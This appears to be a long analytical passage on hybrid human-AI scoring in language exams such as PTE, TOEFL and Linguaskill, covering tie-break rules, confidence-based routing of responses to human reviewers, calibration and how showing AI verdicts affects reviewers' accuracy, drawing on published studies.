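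The formula's assumption that errors are independent did not hold in the 10 datasets. The second human was right 71% of the time when the AI was right and 47% when it was wrong, so the cases that misled the AI often misled people too. *The hybrid confirmation tree* also found that human decisions were more correlated with each other than with the AI's in five of its six datasets. Agreement between two humans is therefore weaker evidence than the formula implies. If p is 0.75 and the second human simply repeats the first one's answer in 30% of cases, the limit falls from 0.90 to 0.84, even if the AI's errors are independent of theirs. Review then no longer improves the AI at 0.85.

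### A tie-break on a many-point scale

PTE Academic, a computer-based English test for university and visa applicants, has used a tie-break rule since 7 August 2025. Pearson's *PTE changes 2025* explains that the AI and a human both score content on seven of the test's 22 question types, and a second human makes the final decision if they differ. Four of the seven require speech: describing an image, retelling a lecture, summarising a group discussion and responding to a situation. The AI alone scores pronunciation and fluency, so PTE combines a tie-break with a division of traits.

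When only two answers are possible, the second human rater must side with either the AI or the first rater, so two of the three always agree on the final decision. But content scores for describing an image run from 0 to 6, according to Pearson's *PTE Academic Test Taker Score Guide*. If the AI gives a 4, the first rater a 3 and the second rater a 5, there is no majority. The average of the three is 4, the same as the AI's score, but the candidate gets a 5 because the second rater decides.

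A disputed score can therefore depend on one noisy rating. In *New Publication*, a note on research with Patz and Wilson, Xiao (2026) reports that raters' systematic biases cause more error in human–machine scoring than the machine's random inconsistency. When a severe rater breaks the tie, the score reflects all of that rater's severity, which averaging would dilute.

Finer scales make this worse because the human and the AI give the same score less often. On a very fine scale they would almost never agree, so the rule would amount to replacing the AI's score with one human's. In the earlier worked example, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.4 bands for the AI and 0.6 for each rater. If the second rater always decides, the typical error is 0.6 bands. Averaging all three scores would reduce it to about 0.31 if the errors are uncorrelated.

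A small disagreement is also poor evidence that the AI is wrong. When the AI and the first rater differ by d bands, the AI's error accounts on average for only 0.4² ÷ (0.4² + 0.6²), or 31%, of the gap, because the AI is usually the more accurate of the two. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, then

AI's average squared error = 0.11 + 0.095d²

A new rater's average squared error is 0.36 regardless of the gap. The new rater's score is therefore more accurate than the AI's only when d is above about 1.6 bands, which would happen in roughly one in 40 responses. Even then, averaging all three scores would be better than using the new rater's alone.

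These figures support something like TOEFL's former arrangement, which averaged the human and AI scores when they differed slightly and brought in a second human when they differed widely. Pearson brings in a second human for any difference. That makes more sense if its raters are more accurate than the AI on content, or if the second rater takes the two earlier scores into account instead of scoring independently.

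### The case for human judgment of content

Detecting memorised answers is a stronger justification for PTE's design than small improvements in accuracy. When Pearson (2025) announced the changes, it said AI and human experts would work together to better detect copied or unoriginal responses. A candidate can recite a memorised description with the fluency, good grammar and advanced vocabulary that an automated scorer tends to reward. A human listener can notice that the description would fit almost any picture.

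Failing to detect a memorised answer causes a large scoring error. Under Pearson's rules, a response that relies on memorised material instead of dealing properly with the question gets 0 for content, and the scoring then stops. If the AI wrongly gives it a 4 for content, the candidate gains those four points and up to ten more for pronunciation and fluency.

Deciding whether the candidate answered the question at all is also close to a yes/no choice, so it suits a tie-break much better than a dispute between a 3 and a 4. A board could therefore have a second human decide whether a response deserves a zero, and average the scores for each other response.

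The board can also adjust how readily the AI flags a response as memorised. *The hybrid confirmation tree* describes the two extremes. If the AI flags everything, a response avoids a zero only when both humans clear it. If the AI flags nothing, a response gets a zero only when both humans reject it. With settings in between, the board can choose how many memorised answers to miss to avoid punishing honest candidates.

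Pearson argues that leaving pronunciation and fluency to the AI is fairer because no human will judge a candidate's accent. Its raters also don't see the candidate's name, photograph or country. But a rater who listens to a recording to score its content still hears the accent, and may give a lower content score to speech that takes more effort to follow. The AI may also have learned an accent bias from the human scores it was trained on.

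PTE's raters may not be fully independent of the AI either. TOEFL Resources' *more on templates and human raters* quotes a Pearson article about software that scores some responses from 0 to 1 for signs of memorised templates and passes this information to the raters. This information could help a rater recognise a template that thousands of candidates have used. But TOEFL Resources points out that some coaches sell students personalised templates that never appear online. The software may give an answer built on one of these a low score, which could reassure the rater when an independent judgment is most useful.

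## Choosing which cases go to a human

In the arrangements described so far, a person judges every response. With routing, an exam board sends only some responses to a human and releases the AI's score for the rest. This saves money, and it can also be more accurate than reviewing every response or none, if the board sends reviewers the cases they judge better than the AI does.

### The gain from routing

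The AI's judgment stands in every case that stays with it, so only the routed cases can change overall accuracy:

gain in accuracy = share of cases routed × (human accuracy − AI accuracy, both on the routed cases)

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested routing on a fact-checking task. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's chatbot and built an AI that searched the web and judged whether each sentence was accurate. Online workers judged the same sentences without AI help. The majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers served as the correct answer. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and the workers' majority vote on 80.6%, so always using the workers' verdict instead of the AI's would have lowered accuracy by about seven percentage points.

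The AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower on 280 of the sentences (14.6%). The AI was right on 60.5% of these, and the workers' majority was right on 71.3%. Sending these sentences to the workers raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points (0.146 × 10.8), to 89.3%. These figures imply that on the other 1,638 sentences, the AI was right about 92% of the time and the workers about 82%.

The human figures are majority votes, with an average of between five and six ratings per sentence, so getting about 30 more sentences right took roughly 1,500 ratings. A board that sends each routed case to one reviewer should expect a smaller gain, unless the reviewer is very good. Jain and colleagues also measured single workers on the routed sentences in two later rounds, the second with people who had practised the task.

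| Who judges the 280 routed sentences | Accuracy on them | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| One worker, second round | 67.3% | 88.7% (calculated) |
| Majority of workers, first round | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| One practised worker, third round | 74.1% | 89.7% |
| A reviewer who is always right | 100% | 93.5% (calculated) |

One practised worker did better than a majority of beginners. But even the practised workers achieved only about a third of the gain a perfect reviewer would have. A board that assumes its reviewers are right whenever they disagree with the AI will therefore greatly overestimate the gain from routing. The AI was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, and practised workers might outperform a stronger model on fewer sentences.

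For scores on a scale, the board can do the same calculation with average squared errors. Suppose the AI's typical error is 0.4 bands overall but 0.9 on the worst tenth of recordings, where a reviewer's is 0.7. Using the reviewer's score on that tenth reduces the average squared error by 0.1 × (0.81 − 0.49), or 0.032, which lowers the typical error from 0.40 to 0.36. Averaging the two scores on those recordings would lower it to 0.33 if their errors were uncorrelated. With an error correlation of 0.5, averaging would be no better than using the reviewer's score alone.

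### Where a confidence figure comes from

One way to measure an AI's confidence is to ask it the same question many times. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted answers, which left about 33. The most common verdict became the AI's judgment, and the share of answers that agreed with it became its confidence. With 33 answers, the sentence went to the workers if 20 agreed (confidence 0.61), but the AI's verdict stood if 21 agreed (0.64). A board could do the same with a language model that scores speech, but it would have to run the model many times per answer.

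Another measure is the speech-recognition software's estimate of how likely it is to have recognized the words correctly. The estimate falls when a recording is noisy or the candidate isn't speaking English. Some AI scorers also measure how closely a response resembles the ones they were trained on. Developers can instead train a separate confidence model on past cases to predict whether the AI's score is right.

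An AI's confidence figures are calibrated if they match its accuracy, so that judgments with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. How much miscalibration harms routing depends on its form. If an AI overstates its confidence by a similar amount on every judgment, its least confident judgments are still its least accurate, so routing works as long as the board sets the threshold from measured accuracy.

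If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, routing is the same as picking cases at random. In the DeepMind experiment, sending a random 14.6% of sentences to the workers would have lowered accuracy by about one point, to 86.7%, because the workers were less accurate overall than the AI.

A scorer's confidence can also be well calibrated on average but not for particular groups. Suppose that at a confidence of 0.8 a scorer is right 85% of the time on common accents and 50% of the time on a rare one. It may look well calibrated overall, but the board will release many wrong scores for speakers with the rare accent. Checking calibration separately for each large group would reveal this, and the board should repeat the check whenever the developer updates the scorer.

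### Setting the threshold

The best threshold depends on the reviewers as well as the AI. Raising it sends more cases to humans, which helps only if the humans are more accurate than the AI on the added cases. Humans can be less accurate on those cases and still be more accurate on average across all the cases they review, so it is easy to set the threshold too high. In the DeepMind experiment, the gain had disappeared by a threshold of about 0.74 because the AI was more accurate than the workers on the extra sentences. With the practised workers' majority votes, the best threshold rose to 0.70, though it was only 0.1 points better than 0.62.

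To find the threshold, a board needs human judgments on cases at every level of confidence, including those it expects to leave with the AI. It can then group the cases by confidence, compare both sets of judgments with a panel's, and find the level at which the AI becomes more accurate than the reviewers. The groups have to be fairly large, because even with 280 sentences, the workers' advantage of 10.8 points has a standard error of roughly 4.

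The board should then test the threshold on new cases, since the best of many thresholds on one set of data will usually look better than it is. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't use separate data to set their threshold. Routing at 0.62 worked again in the third round, where majority votes brought overall accuracy to 90.3%. That round had new human ratings but the same sentences and AI verdicts, so it doesn't show how well the threshold would work on other sentences.

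If reviewers are more accurate than the AI at every level of AI confidence, sending them every case gives the most accurate results. The confidence threshold for review then depends on how much the board is willing to spend.

### Routing in Linguaskill and TOEFL

Linguaskill is a Cambridge English test that employers and universities use. Xu, Brenchley and colleagues (2020), in *Building a validity argument for the Speaking test*, describe how its speaking section combined an automarker with examiners. A response went to an examiner if it met any of five conditions:

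- The automarker was unsure of its score, because the response was unlike its training data.
- The speech-recognition software had low confidence in its transcript, a measure called Language Quality.
- The recording was noisy, distorted or otherwise unclear.
- The automarker's score was very low.
- The automarker's score was very high.

The last two conditions were there because the automarker was less reliable at the ends of the scale, where it scored weak speakers too high and strong ones too low.

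Cambridge's researchers set the five thresholds by trying every combination from a grid of possible values on 9,286 tests that examiners had also marked. They counted a test as mismarked if the automarker and the examiners differed by more than one level on the European scale of language ability (the CEFR), which happened in 3.4% of tests. They looked for high recall, the share of mismarked tests that the rules catch, and chose thresholds with a recall of 0.96. The trade-off was low precision, the share of routed tests that are mismarked.

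The automarker alone gave the same level as the examiners in 56.8% of tests, and the hybrid system did so in 95.6%. Much of that rise is automatic, because when a test goes to an examiner, the examiner's mark becomes the result and the comparison counts it as correct. Xu and colleagues say only that examiners marked "a large proportion" of tests. The share must be at least 39%, the difference between the two agreement rates, because routing can remove a disagreement only in a test that it sends to an examiner. If the scores released without an examiner's mark were no better than the automarker's average, the share would be about 90%. Even at 39%, no more than one routed test in 12 was mismarked by the researchers' definition.

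Sending so many cases to examiners may still have been sensible in 2020, because the examiners were reliable. When five of them marked the same 60 candidates, a single examiner's mark for the whole test had a reliability of 0.91. But agreement with examiners can't show how much closer the hybrid results were to the true scores.

In *Assessing L2 English speaking using automated scoring technology* (2021), Xu, Jones and two colleagues compared the automarker's scores with examiners' averages, after adjusting for each examiner's severity. The automarker was very consistent but slightly lenient, mainly with weak speakers. A board can correct steady leniency by adjusting the scores, which costs less than sending recordings to examiners. Language Quality is a better basis than leniency for choosing which recordings to send, because it helped to predict when the automarker's scores were reliable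 and also flagged abnormal speech.

Cambridge English's *Quality Assurance for Linguaskill Speaking & Writing* (2025) describes a new version of the test in which at least three examiners share the marking of each candidate's five speaking tasks.

TOEFL has moved the other way, and since January 2026 human raters have scored only a random sample of speaking responses and those on which the AI engine has low confidence or runs into difficulty. The account of scoring in the manual by Manna and colleagues doesn't give the threshold or the share of responses that humans score, so outsiders can't calculate the gain. But TOEFL's raters agree with one another very closely, so they may well be more accurate than the engine even on responses it scores with high confidence. If so, the new rule saves time and money but makes scores on individual responses somewhat less accurate.

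### Routing by the effect on the result

A scoring error matters most to a candidate when it changes the final result. *Enhancing Marker Scoring Accuracy through Ordinal Confidence Modelling in Educational Assessments* (Chakravarty, Brenchley and colleagues, 2025) describes a confidence model for a Cambridge writing exam that reflects this. For each essay, the model estimates the probability of every possible score, then adds up the probabilities of the scores in the same level as the automarker's score. If the automarker's score is just above a cut-off, a good deal of the probability lies below the cut-off, so confidence is low even if the score is probably only a point out. An equally uncertain score in the middle of a level gets high confidence, because a small error there would not change the level.

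They tested several versions of the model on 644 essays by 322 candidates. Fifteen examiners had marked every essay, and their average mark, adjusted for examiner severity, served as the reference. Releasing every automarker score put 91.6% of candidates at the right level. The table shows the most scores any version could release while keeping agreement with the reference at higher percentages.

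| Candidates at the right level | Automarker scores released |
|---|---|
| 100% | 47% |
| 99% | 69% |
| 98% | 79% |
| 97% | 84% |

Finding the last few errors takes a lot of human marking. The automarker got the level wrong for about 27 candidates, and catching all of them meant holding back some 340 of the 644 essays. Chakravarty and colleagues also report 95% agreement with 99% of scores released, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. Holding back the remaining 1%, about six essays, could correct the level of at most six candidates and raise agreement to about 93.5%.

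The results assume that each essay held back gets the 15-examiner average. A single examiner would sometimes put a candidate at the wrong level, especially near a cut-off, where most of the held-back essays fall. The released scores could also contain errors despite the 100% agreement in this sample. The released essays amount to about 150 candidates' work, and a system that got 2% of levels wrong would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in a group that size.

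Many speaking exams combine the scores for several answers into an overall grade, so a wrong score on one answer may not affect the grade. In *Using Sampling to Estimate and Improve Performance of Automated Scoring Systems*, Singla, Krishna and colleagues (2021) used this to decide which answers humans should score when there is money for only some of them. From past data they worked out how often the human score was, say, a high B1 when the machine had given a low B1. For each answer, they multiplied the probability of each possible human score by the change it would make to the candidate's overall grade, and added up the results. Answers with a higher total were more likely to go to a human.

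The researchers tested this on a speaking exam with six questions, taken mostly by candidates in the Philippines. One AI scorer gave the right overall grade to 66% of candidates. The table shows its accuracy after humans scored some of the answers.

| Answers scored by humans | Chosen at random | Chosen by uncertainty | Chosen by expected effect on the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 70% | 74% |
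| 20% | 72% | 73% | 82% |
| 40% | 78% | 80% | 88% |

Sending the most uncertain answers to a human did little better than choosing at random, but Singla and colleagues measured uncertainty crudely. They gave every answer with the same machine score the same uncertainty, however clear or strange the recording was. Estimating confidence separately for each recording might have worked much better.

The researchers also wanted a guarantee of how accurate the final grades were. They couldn't get one from the answers humans had already scored, because the method had picked answers that the system was likely to have graded wrongly. They therefore drew a second sample of candidates, compared the system's grades with the human grades, and reported the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for accuracy. About 200 candidates were enough for a stable estimate.

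Both the gains and the guarantee rest on the assumption that the human score is correct. This sets human accuracy in the routing formula to 100%, so under that assumption routing can never do harm. A board that uses the method should draw the second sample in the same way but have several raters score it, so that the guarantee would cover accuracy and not just agreement.

### Cases that are hard for everyone

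Cases that an AI is unsure about are often difficult for people too. In the DeepMind experiment, the workers' majority was right on about 82% of the sentences that stayed with the AI, but only 71.3% of those routed to them because the AI was unsure. Among the routed sentences, single workers in the second round were right 61.5% of the time where the AI was wrong and 71.3% where it was right. In every 100 routed sentences, one worker would correct about 24 of the AI's mistakes and introduce 17 new ones.

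A speaking exam has the same problem with bad recordings. If a faulty microphone cuts off the ends of words, a reviewer can't hear them either and may guess from the candidate's general fluency. But people are good at following speech through background noise, and an examiner who has taught speakers with a particular accent may understand them easily when the software doesn't. Reviewers could be much more accurate than the AI on one kind of routed case and less accurate on another, so a board with rules like Linguaskill's should calculate the gain separately for each. If reviewers do no better than the AI on distorted recordings, letting the candidate record the answer again would be more useful than human review.

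Sending low-scoring candidates to a human needs the same check. The Linguaskill automarker was less reliable with weak speakers, but so were the human raters in Youn's study of paired speaking tests. Sending these candidates to one examiner may replace a consistent error, which the board could have corrected, with a random one.

### Errors the AI is sure about

Routing by confidence can't correct a mistake that the AI makes confidently. An AI that gives the same wrong answer 50 times out of 50 has a confidence of 1. The DeepMind fact-checker made about 236 errors, and roughly 125 of them were in sentences that never reached the workers. A scorer that has learned from thousands of biased human scores to mark down an accent may be most confident when it repeats the bias.

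An automated system can repeat an error for years without anyone noticing. In June 2026 Ofqual fined Cambridge English £875,000 over wrong results in IELTS listening and reading tests. The marking system used no machine learning. It compared answers with lists experts had written, and marked some answers wrongly every time. The errors affected more than 60,000 candidates in tests taken between 2023 and 2025, and Cambridge found them only during a system update in September 2025, according to Burns (2026), in *Cambridge English fined £875k for incorrect results due to marking errors*.

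For this reason, exam boards also send a human any unusual answers that may involve malpractice, along with a random sample of answers. Cambridge English's *A guide to hybrid marking of Writing* (2025) describes using both alongside a confidence model in Cambridge's digital writing exams.

Malpractice checks catch responses that seem easy to score automatically. Speaking another language usually produces a low Language Quality score, which identified all 19 non-English responses among 284 in a Linguaskill trial. But a memorised speech in fluent English is easy to transcribe, so it needs a separate check. This check should flag few responses, but a reviewer can be much more accurate than the AI on them. Suppose it flags one response in 200, and half of those are memorised speeches that deserve 0 but got 4 from the AI. The AI's average squared error on flagged responses is then about 8. A reviewer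 with an average squared error of 0.36 would reduce the average across the whole exam by 0.005 × 7.6, or about 0.04. If the AI's overall average squared error is 0.16, this is a reduction of nearly a quarter.

A random sample can reveal errors that nobody thought to check for. It also shows how accurate the AI is on responses it scores with high confidence, which the board needs to know to judge whether its threshold is still right. The rarer the error, the larger the sample must be. For a 95% chance of including at least one example, a board needs about 300 responses if the error affects one in 100, and about 3,000 if it affects one in 1,000.

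In a speaking exam, a single disagreement may be the rater's mistake, so the board has to look for a pattern. Suppose the AI scores speakers with a certain accent 0.2 bands too low, and the typical errors are 0.4 bands for the AI and 0.6 for a rater. The differences between their scores then have a standard deviation of about 0.72, and the board needs some 50 recordings of that accent before the gap is twice its standard error. If only 2% of candidates have the accent, a random sample would have to contain about 2,600 recordings. Sampling extra recordings from small groups leaves far fewer recordings to review. The raters also have to be free of the bias, or the comparison won't reveal it.

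The board can keep the sampled human scores for measurement and change a candidate's result only after further raters have confirmed an error. If its raters are less accurate than the AI on confident cases, replacing the AI's scores with theirs would make the sampled candidates' results slightly worse.

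## Deciding what the reviewer sees

The exam board can show a reviewer the AI's score, its reasons, the evidence behind the score, or only the recording. This choice affects how accurate the reviewer is and how much the board can learn from the reviewer's score.

### Accepting wrong scores and rejecting right ones

Reviewers who see the AI's judgment can make two opposite mistakes. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong judgment they would have avoided alone, and under-reliance is rejecting a correct one. Suppose a memorised speech deserves 0. If the AI gives it 4, a reviewer who would have spotted the memorisation alone but lets the 4 stand has over-relied on the AI. If the AI gives it 0 and the reviewer raises the score to 3 because the candidate sounded natural, the reviewer has under-relied on the AI.

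Reviewers can rely on the AI too much or too little, and reducing one mistake often increases the other. A display that pulls reviewers towards the AI's judgment makes them more accurate where the AI is right and less accurate where it is wrong.

### How a displayed score changes the meaning of agreement

Suppose an AI gets 80% of pass or fail decisions right, and a reviewer who hasn't seen them gets 75% right. If their errors are independent, they agree on 65% of candidates, and 92% of the decisions they agree on are right. Now suppose the reviewer sees the AI's decision first and accepts it in half of all cases without really listening. They now agree on 82.5% of candidates, but their agreement is weaker evidence that a decision is right, because only 85% of the agreed decisions are.

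The same thing happens with scores on a scale. In the earlier example, the typical error was 0.4 bands for the AI and 0.6 for the reviewer. If their errors start out independent and the reviewer moves halfway towards a displayed AI score, the reviewer's typical error falls to 0.36, but the correlation between their errors rises from 0 to about 0.55. The average squared difference between the two scores drops from 0.52 to 0.13, although the AI is no more accurate. A board that subtracted the reviewer's usual error variance (0.6² = 0.36) from that difference, as the PRMSE method requires, would get a negative estimate of the AI's average squared error.

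Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect with 410 online workers, who labelled the themes in quotes from community conversations. Some worked unaided, and others saw labels suggested by a language model. Five people labelled each quote, and the majority decided which labels applied. The workers who saw suggestions adopted many of them, which significantly changed the mix of labels. When the researchers used these labels to evaluate the model that made the suggestions, its measured performance rose significantly.

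The suggestions didn't make the workers faster, but in most comparisons they made them more confident. The themes were a matter of interpretation, so the experiment can't show whether the assisted labels were better or worse. It does show that if reviewers have seen the AI's score, a board can't use their scores as an independent test of the AI.

### Results from 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on showing people an AI's output. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

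On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The difference, Hedges' g, was −0.23, or about a quarter of a standard deviation (95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did beat people working alone, by 0.64. The average also hides a sharp split:

| Better when working alone | Combination compared with the better one |
|---|---|
| Human | +0.46 |
| AI | −0.54 |

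The −0.54 figure compares the AI plus a human with the AI alone, so it matters most to an exam board whose AI is more accurate than its reviewers.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They didn't test that explanation in their meta-analysis, but it fits both results.

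Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so they don't cover recent AI systems. Unless people get better at using AI advice as AI improves, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews, where the AI did better alone than with a person.

Reviewers might improve if they had a chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), first posted in December 2025, reanalyzes the same 74 papers. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers gave feedback, and the reanalysis compared them with the rest.

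| Type of study | Combination compared with the better one |
|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 |
| Feedback | +0.12 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | −0.31 |
| AI explanations and feedback | +0.30 |

This pattern makes sense, because people can learn which explanations to trust only if they find out which ones led to right answers. But the evidence is weak. The +0.30 estimate comes from 24 results, and its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways.

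Good feedback is harder to give in a speaking exam. If a board tells reviewers what score one other rater gave, much of the feedback will be that rater's random error. Reviewers would learn more from practice recordings with scores averaged over a large panel.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Accurate advice can fail to improve people's judgments. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, with and without an AI's predictions. Accuracy was measured against the average judgment of five specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average.

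When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%. They became more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and less accurate when it was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted several models of how the radiologists changed their minds. The model that fitted best was

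log-odds after seeing the AI = 0.26 × evidence from the AI + 0.88 × log-odds before

A radiologist who used the AI's evidence fully would give it a weight of 1, so 0.26 is far too low. Underweighting alone limits the benefit of advice but doesn't make decisions worse, because the radiologist still moves in the right direction. The harm came from radiologists treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

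Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients. A radiologist who has noticed a shadow puts the probability at 50%, and the AI gives 30%, based partly on the same shadow. If the AI normally gives 60% for shadows like this one, its 30% is evidence against disease, and the radiologist's estimate should fall. The formula instead raises the estimate to about 59%, because it compares the AI's 30% with the usual 10%. In the experiment, radiologists' estimates rose on average when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, whereas correct use of both sources would have lowered them.

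A speaking examiner could easily do the same, lowering the score for long pauses and then lowering it again after seeing a low AI score that comes largely from those pauses.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. Giving radiologists the patient's clinical history, which the AI lacked, was more useful than showing them its prediction, and reduced their average error by 4%. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports Moehring's related suggestion that a slightly weaker AI could help a team more if its information were independent of what the human already sees.

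### Rejecting a good lie detector

People can also lose much of an accurate AI's benefit by overruling it. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether written accounts of events such as car accidents and operations were true. Each account came with a judgment from a fictitious AI. Participants were told that the AI was either 89% or 54% accurate, and the judgments they saw were right about that often.

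The researchers measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a true account is rated more truthful than a false one. Guessing gives 0.50. The better AI scored 0.90, but people who saw its judgments scored 0.76. With the weaker AI, people scored 0.57 and the AI 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone saw an AI's judgment, so the study can't show how well these participants would have done alone. Earlier research found that people are close to chance at this task, so the better AI probably helped them, but they would have done much better by copying it.

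Participants resisted the AI's judgments most when it judged that someone was lying. On a 100-point scale, they moved the better AI's judgments of lying an average of 17 points towards truthful, but its judgments of truthfulness only 3 points towards lying. They also moved further from judgments of lying that the AI made with high confidence, partly because a confident judgment is near the end of the scale, so even someone who ignored the AI would usually give a score far from it. But people may also dislike calling someone a liar, and those who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies tended to depart from its judgments more.

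An exam board should expect similar reluctance when an AI flags a speech as memorised. A reviewer who confirms the flag gives the candidate 0 and, in effect, makes an accusation. Displaying "95% likely to be memorised" may not persuade a reviewer who thinks the speech sounded natural.

### Evidence without a verdict

The DeepMind fact-checking study offers the most detailed comparison of displays. After finding that routing low-confidence sentences to people improved accuracy, Jain and colleagues tested whether the AI could help people with those same sentences. They divided online workers into ten groups of about 70. One group worked unaided, and eight saw different combinations of the AI's output:

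- the web searches it had run and their results
- the quotations it had selected as evidence
- its reasoning about each claim
- its verdict
- its confidence in the verdict

The tenth group saw a short "debate", in which one AI output argued that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate.

The table shows how often individual workers were right on the 280 sentences that routing would send to a human. The AI was right on 60.5% of them.

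| What workers saw | All sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | 45% (calculated) |

(Jain and colleagues also give the unaided figure as 69.3% in one place, but 67.3% is consistent with the other two columns.)

Seeing the AI's verdict and reasoning helped reviewers a great deal when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, the harm per sentence was slightly larger than that benefit. Every display that paired a verdict with reasoning or a confidence figure led to significant over-reliance. A verdict alone had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. Neither search results alone nor the debate significantly changed overall accuracy.

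The display that showed the AI's evidence without its verdict was the only one that clearly helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The AI may often have found useful pages but drawn the wrong conclusion from them, in which case a person could still draw the right one. The overall gain had a p-value of 0.023, but it is less certain than it looks. With nine displays to compare with the baseline, there was roughly a one in five chance that at least one would reach that level by luck.

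The table also suggests when a verdict would be worth showing. If q is the share of cases the AI gets right,

reviewer's accuracy = q × accuracy when the AI is right + (1 − q) × accuracy when it is wrong

Suppose workers' accuracy in the last two columns stayed the same as q changed. Showing reviewers the AI's reasoning and verdict along with the evidence would then be the best choice only if the AI were right between about 74% and 76% of the time. Below that range, showing the evidence alone would be better, and above it, using the AI's verdict without a human would be better. Other reviewers would have different figures, but a board can do the same calculation with its own.

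Warnings and a bonus did little to prevent over-reliance. Workers saw warnings in several places on the display that the AI could be misleading. In a separate test, Jain and colleagues offered workers a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their answers right. Workers who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict still did much worse than unaided workers on the sentences the AI got wrong.

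### The effect of practice

Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from workers who saw evidence, to test how much it could add to routing. Individual workers were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences, and their majority votes were right on 84.5%. Using the majority votes for the routed sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for routing to unaided workers and 87.7% for the AI alone.

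The evidence may not account for all of the extra two points. Workers from the earlier rounds could take part again, so some had more practice than the workers who gave the unaided ratings.

In the later round with practised workers, evidence no longer significantly improved accuracy on the routed sentences. The fullest display, which included the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, reduced accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

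| What practised workers saw | Overall accuracy with routing and majority votes |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Everything, including verdict and confidence | 88.9% |

Practised workers had probably learned to find good evidence themselves, so the AI's search saved them less effort, but its wrong verdicts could still mislead them. If an exam board tests a display on new recruits, the result may therefore not hold for its experienced examiners, or even for the same recruits a few months later.

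### Speaking raters who see machine scores

There is very little evidence from speaking exams. In *Investigation of the Effects of Automatic Scoring Technology on Human Raters' Performances*, Luo and colleagues (2016) gave raters ten machine scores for different aspects of a learner's pronunciation, stress and intonation. The raters saw these scores on a radar chart, with no overall machine score, and made the final judgment.

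The machine scores significantly affected the raters' judgments. With enough training samples, non-experts' scores could be about as reliable as experts'. Non-experts might therefore help a board that is short of experienced examiners, but reliability can rise simply because the raters all saw the same chart. To find out whether the chart brought raters closer to the true score, the board would need ratings from a panel that hadn't seen the chart.

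The study is also a decade old, and speech scoring has improved a great deal since. Apparently, no published experiment has randomly assigned trained speaking examiners to see or not see a modern AI's score and then compared their accuracy. For now, boards have to extrapolate from studies of X-rays, lie detection and fact-checking. Each case in those studies had one of two correct answers, whereas a speaking performance's true score can lie anywhere on a scale. When it lies between the reviewer's score and the AI's, a compromise can be closer to it than either.

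### Choosing the order

The safest choice is for reviewers to listen and record a score before they see anything from the AI. This gives the board an independent judgment to compare with the AI's, and to keep even if the reviewer later changes the score. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels speakers' characteristics from text in several languages, uses this order to avoid biasing annotators towards the model's answers. Revealing the model's labels afterwards still exposed some oversights, such as annotators missing that the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggested a vegetarian speaker.

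Jain and colleagues cite research in which requiring people to decide before seeing AI advice reduced over-reliance on it. But people who decide first may still combine their own judgment with the AI's badly. In one version of the radiology experiment, 35 radiologists diagnosed every X-ray without the AI before they saw its predictions. Agarwal and colleagues found double-counting in data that included these radiologists' answers.

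A board can avoid that problem by combining the scores itself. In the worked example with independent errors, a reviewer who sees the AI's score and moves only a quarter of the way towards it has a typical error of 0.46 bands, which is worse than the AI's 0.40. If the board instead combines the reviewer's original score with the AI's, using the best weights, the typical error is 0.33. When the board only wants a more accurate score, the reviewer doesn't need to see the AI's.

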